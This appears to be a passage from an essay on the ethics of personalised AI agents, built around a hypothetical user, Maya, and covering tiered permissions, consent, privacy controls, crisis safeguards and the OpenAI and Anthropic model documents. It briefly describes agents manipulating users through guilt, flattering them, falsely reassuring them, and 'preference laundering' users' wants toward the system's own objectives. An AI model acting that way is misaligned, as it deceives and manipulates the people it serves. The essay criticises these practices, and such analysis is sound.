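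The options left to her are therefore an overlap of several sets:

$$Z = C \cap L \cap P \cap A$$

$C$ is what the model can do, $L$ is what the law allows, and $P$ and $A$ are what the provider and the application company allow. A new restriction at any level can shrink $Z$ but never enlarge it. Kirk and colleagues would have the agent refuse most requests that break a first-tier rule, but it could respond to a request that touches a second-tier rule with a warning or an offer of support.

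The tiers establish who makes each decision, but not what it should be. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled which risks belong in which tier. Gârbacea suggests that users should control behaviour that mainly affects themselves, such as tone and length, while behaviour that affects others should be the same for everyone. Sensitive subjects, emotional conversations and vulnerable users fall in between and need safeguards.

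This principle doesn't quite fit Gârbacea's list, which keeps factual accuracy the same for everyone. If the agent falsely tells Maya that her letter is safe to send, she is the one who may lose her home. A better reason to insist on accuracy is that good advisers don't mislead the people they advise.

### Starting from how a good assistant behaves

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that only matches preferences misses those reasons and values. Preferences also change over time and conflict between situations, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. The standard theory of rational choice explains how to pursue a set of preferences but does not cover whether they are acceptable.

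On one view, each AI system should meet the standards of its social role rather than simply satisfy preferences, so a general-purpose agent should act as a good assistant would. Preferences still matter, because a good assistant usually does as people ask. For example, a good accountant lets her client decide how often they meet, but she tells him about a loss even if he prefers good news.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which people with different values agree on principles through a fair process. Since nobody can hold such a negotiation before every reply, the paper proposes approximations that take fewer resources. For example, one could ask whether users would have good reason to reject a rule that lets companies learn what makes them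 feel guilty and sell a bank the chance to use it to influence them. They clearly would, and the bank could still advertise in other ways.

*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) starts from respect and care. People tend to react to conversational agents as they would to a person, so a polite sentence can hurt in the wrong context. The paper's example is "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" It draws on philosophy, healthcare and psychological research on motivation to identify autonomy, competence and self-worth as three things an agent should affirm in its users.

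To respect a user's autonomy, an agent shouldn't manipulate her or act for her without permission, and should express uncertainty instead of drawing firm conclusions from her past behaviour. To respect her competence, it should explain what her choices involve and avoid talking down to her. To respect her self-worth, it should take what she says seriously and remember painful subjects to avoid upsetting her.

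This last duty reverses the company's use of Maya's promise to her mother. A respectful agent could store the promise as a reason to be careful when her mother comes up.

However, this approach still requires asking users. They differ, for example, on whether being called by their first name is friendly or patronising, and Alberts and colleagues let users negotiate such things. Some of the duties that Alberts and colleagues describe also conflict. Waiting until a user requests help would be a mistake if her letter could get her evicted, and remembering painful subjects means storing sensitive information. There is also no long tradition that defines a good conversational agent, which may act as tutor, friend and shop assistant in the same evening.

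I find the third view the most convincing starting point because it explains why accuracy and loyalty matter even when nobody asks for them. But it needs something like the tiers to settle who decides, and users' answers to settle what treating each user well involves.

### The charges of paternalism and company power

Limits on personalisation will sometimes stop adults from getting what they knowingly want. If a provider bans shaming, a smoker can't have an agent that shames him into quitting, even though his informed request could have made the shaming permissible. The provider can't justify the ban to him by saying it is for his own good, because he can reply that his own good is for him to decide.

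A better defence of the ban is that it protects other people. Workers can't waive a legal minimum wage, because employers could otherwise demand the waiver from everyone they hired. Similarly, if users could permit any kind of emotional pressure, companies could put that permission on every set-up form, and many people would tick it without understanding it as well as the smoker does. Under the ban, the smoker can still ask a friend to shame him. This defence doesn't justify every limit. For example, companies would gain little by pressing people to accept an agent that swears, so a ban on swearing needs some other reason.

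The objection that limits give companies power is harder to answer. Kirk and colleagues note that the top tier in their framework has the most control, because a provider's restrictions apply to every application built on its model. Their proposal relies on companies to act in good faith or on regulators to make them do so.

In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its own rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. It argues that training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI writes the rules at the top of the chain, so it can't avoid such judgements altogether.

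Removing the limits wouldn't remove this power, because the company would still choose the defaults and the questions on the form. But outsiders can share it. Gârbacea calls for open deliberation about the limits, ways to contest them, and independent audits. Lawmakers could set the limits that companies have a financial reason to avoid, such as a ban on selling influence, and leave rules about swearing to the companies, since users who dislike one company's rule can go elsewhere. Competition is less likely to protect users from flattery, because people tend to prefer agents that flatter them.

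### Safeguards for permission

The second premise of the argument from asking is that Maya's answers are valid consent. It fails partly because a tick beside "memory" covers too many purposes. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) would require a company to get separate permissions to infer things about a user, select what she sees, sell or analyse her data, train models on it, and let its staff read it.

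In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a patient asks what a blood pressure reading means. The conversation could also go to an analytics log, a training dataset and a pharmaceutical advertising platform, but the patient can turn off each of these and still get the same answer. Separate permissions make consent more specific, but they also mean more questions for the user. Kochar and colleagues warn that this could repeat the web's problem of too many cookie banners. To reduce the number of questions, they would let an agent use only the data a task requires, so that the company has to ask only when it wants more.

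Permission also has to accompany the data when one agent passes it to another. If Maya's agent books a holiday, it may pass her name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent. Kochar and colleagues attach the user's preferences to each message. In another prototype, a user makes eight ordinary searches, including ones about the side effects of a diabetes drug and signs of anxiety. If the user hasn't stated a preference, the system builds a profile covering health, money, housing, mental health and work. If they have, it still makes the inferences but doesn't keep them, and the search results are the same.

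Current products offer much less control. In an October 2026 audit of 30 AI products from 18 companies, Kochar and colleagues found documented ways to refuse the sale or sharing of data for advertising in 14 of the 29 products where this was relevant. Only 6 of the 30 let users refuse review by company staff. The audit covered what companies document, not whether the controls work.

These controls have limits. A recipient can ignore the attached preferences, and a user can't inspect a company's servers to check whether this has happened. The proposal also deliberately leaves out harms caused by an agent's replies, so an agent could honour all of Maya's privacy settings and still make her feel guilty.

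Asking again helps when an agent's abilities change. In one prototype, a user allows an assistant to read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds tools that send email and track behaviour, and both stay off until the user approves them. Asking again repairs the second premise by keeping consent up to date, but frequent requests become tiresome. It does less for the third premise, that Maya's preferences are her own, because the agent may have shaped her new answers.

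A good non-personalised mode helps with both premises. If Maya can refuse personalisation without losing access to a capable agent, she is freer to refuse. She can also ask both versions the same question and compare the replies. But the company has to maintain two good versions, and the non-personalised one will still reflect the tastes of whoever trained it. It may also be less private than it sounds. Kochar and colleagues found that Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps incognito chats for 24 hours.

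Letting users take their memories to another company also makes consent more voluntary, because they lose less by leaving. But the exported file may contain private facts about Maya's mother, or a record that Maya can be swayed by guilt, and she could take this information to a company that treats her worse. She should be able to read the file and remove parts of it before it is transferred.

### Safeguards for the other premises

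The first premise, that Maya's answers reflect what she wants, is more plausible if she can correct how the agent interprets them. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and to have their instructions override its inferences. Alberts and colleagues suggest showing users inferences in plain language, such as "likes make-up tutorials", so they can dispute them.

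This also partly supports the third premise, since Maya can't reflect on influences she doesn't know about. But reading "responds to guilt" could upset her, and anyone who picked up her phone could read it. Correcting a profile also takes work. Kirk and colleagues point out that this work may fall most heavily on minorities, because the defaults suit them least.

The fourth and fifth premises concern Maya's interests and manipulation. Gârbacea describes a threat to both premises called preference laundering, in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. A ban on using profiles for anyone's ends but the user's would remove much of the reason to do this. The ban should cover the company's own sales as well as sponsors', because making users feel guilty to get them to renew a subscription is no better than doing so to promote a bank.

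The ban would cost the company advertising income, and it might respond by raising prices or offering less to people who don't pay. Some users would miss offers they would have liked. The company would still have to test the agent for flattery and tell people how it influences them, because the ban wouldn't make the agent's advice good or its methods fair.

### Children and people in crisis

These safeguards mostly depend on the user being able to understand a question and act on the answer. It makes sense to ask a ten-year-old whether an explanation is too long, but she can't judge what a company might do with six years of her secrets. Asking her parents helps, but they can misjudge the risks too, and a teenager may need to talk about something she can't tell them. A child's tastes and values are also still forming, so it is especially hard to tell which of her later preferences the agent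 produced.

Some protections for children should therefore apply whatever the child or her parents request. An agent shouldn't keep a record of a child's emotional weak points, use her chats to sell her things, or encourage her to rely on it instead of other people.

An adult's preferences may be sound when they state them but wrong for a later crisis. Suppose a man, thinking of his job applications, asks an agent to criticise him bluntly and not to suggest getting help. Months later, he writes that he wants to die. The agent should drop the bluntness and tell him where he can get immediate help, even though he asked it not to.

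Recognising a crisis is difficult. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 100,000 conversations it would catch 90 crises and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. This favours beginning with responses that do little harm when mistaken, such as a kind question or a phone number. Calling the police on the basis of such an alarm alone would usually be a mistake.

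### What developers promise in their own documents

Developers have begun to publish standards that go beyond following instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version of OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. This version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how models should use memories and other context to judge what people intend and prefer.

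The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a different test for reliance, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case it is fine for Claude to write it. If she does want to learn, the same help could work against her. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while encouraging them to find other sources. The constitution permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant.

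Both documents weigh against the remark about Maya's mother, because it doesn't help Maya understand her choice and the agent has no good evidence that her mother would be sad. They differ more over companionship. OpenAI's idea of agency focuses on whether Maya becomes better able to run her life, while Anthropic's test allows her to depend on the agent if she would approve of doing so after thinking it over. The weakness of Anthropic's test is that Claude has to guess what she would approve of.

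OpenAI's arrangement resembles the tiers proposed by Kirk and colleagues, since the company sets boundaries for developers, who set boundaries for users. Anthropic's document is closer to an ethics of roles, because it compares Claude to a trusted person who cares about the user's well-being. Each company still writes its own document and can change it.

Publishing a standard doesn't guarantee that models meet it or that it settles difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that in many of its new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't show what a model should do when considerations conflict. Such a conflict makes Maya's case difficult, because following her request, protecting her and respecting her can require different replies.

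### Maya's set-up redesigned

A better form for Maya need not be longer than the original, which asked about four things. The new one also has four questions.

| What the company asks | What her answer permits |
|---|---|
| Which of these two replies do you prefer? (Both give the same advice, one warmly and one plainly.) | A change of tone, but not a kinder verdict on her letter |
| May the agent remember what you tell it? | Storing her own statements and using them to answer her |
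| May it also draw conclusions about you? | Notes marked as guesses, which she can correct before the agent uses them |
| Should it encourage you to save with figures, with reminders of your target, or with a message you write yourself? | The method she chooses and no other |

Advertising and training stay off unless the company asks about them separately. If Maya wants her promise to count, she can write "You promised Mum" and have the agent show it, word for word, whenever she asks about something that costs more than 100 euros. The message appeals to her feelings, but she chose the words and knows when she will see them.

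After two weeks, the company asks her again about tone and encouragement, because by then she has seen how the agent behaves. It also asks before giving the agent a new ability or access to a new source, such as her email. Every six months she reviews the whole form on a separate page, which shows her original answers beside her current ones. The agent doesn't write this page or discuss it with her, and for the week before each review it stops encouraging her to save.

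The page can't show whether the agent has changed what she wants. The company could find out how the agent affects users in general by randomly assigning some volunteers to receive no encouragement to save, then comparing how their wishes and those of the other volunteers change over six months.

The agent never does certain things, even if Maya asks for them. It doesn't use her profile to sell her anything. If she wants offers, it can show her labelled ones based only on the question she has just asked. It doesn't claim to know how her mother feels or build a profile of her mother, who hasn't agreed to one. And it doesn't tell her that a dangerous letter is safe, although it can be as gentle as she likes about the risk of eviction.

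The application also never records which emotional appeals work on Maya. This is the hardest of these rules to defend, because she might understand such a record and sincerely want it. But the company could use the record for almost any purpose, and it couldn't easily tell her informed request from a box ticked carelessly. Maya loses some effective encouragement, though her own message replaces part of it.

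Finally, she can't give up the option to switch off the encouragement. If she tells the agent to stop showing her message, it stops at once. If she then says she has decided on the 180-euro headphones, it helps her find them at a good price.
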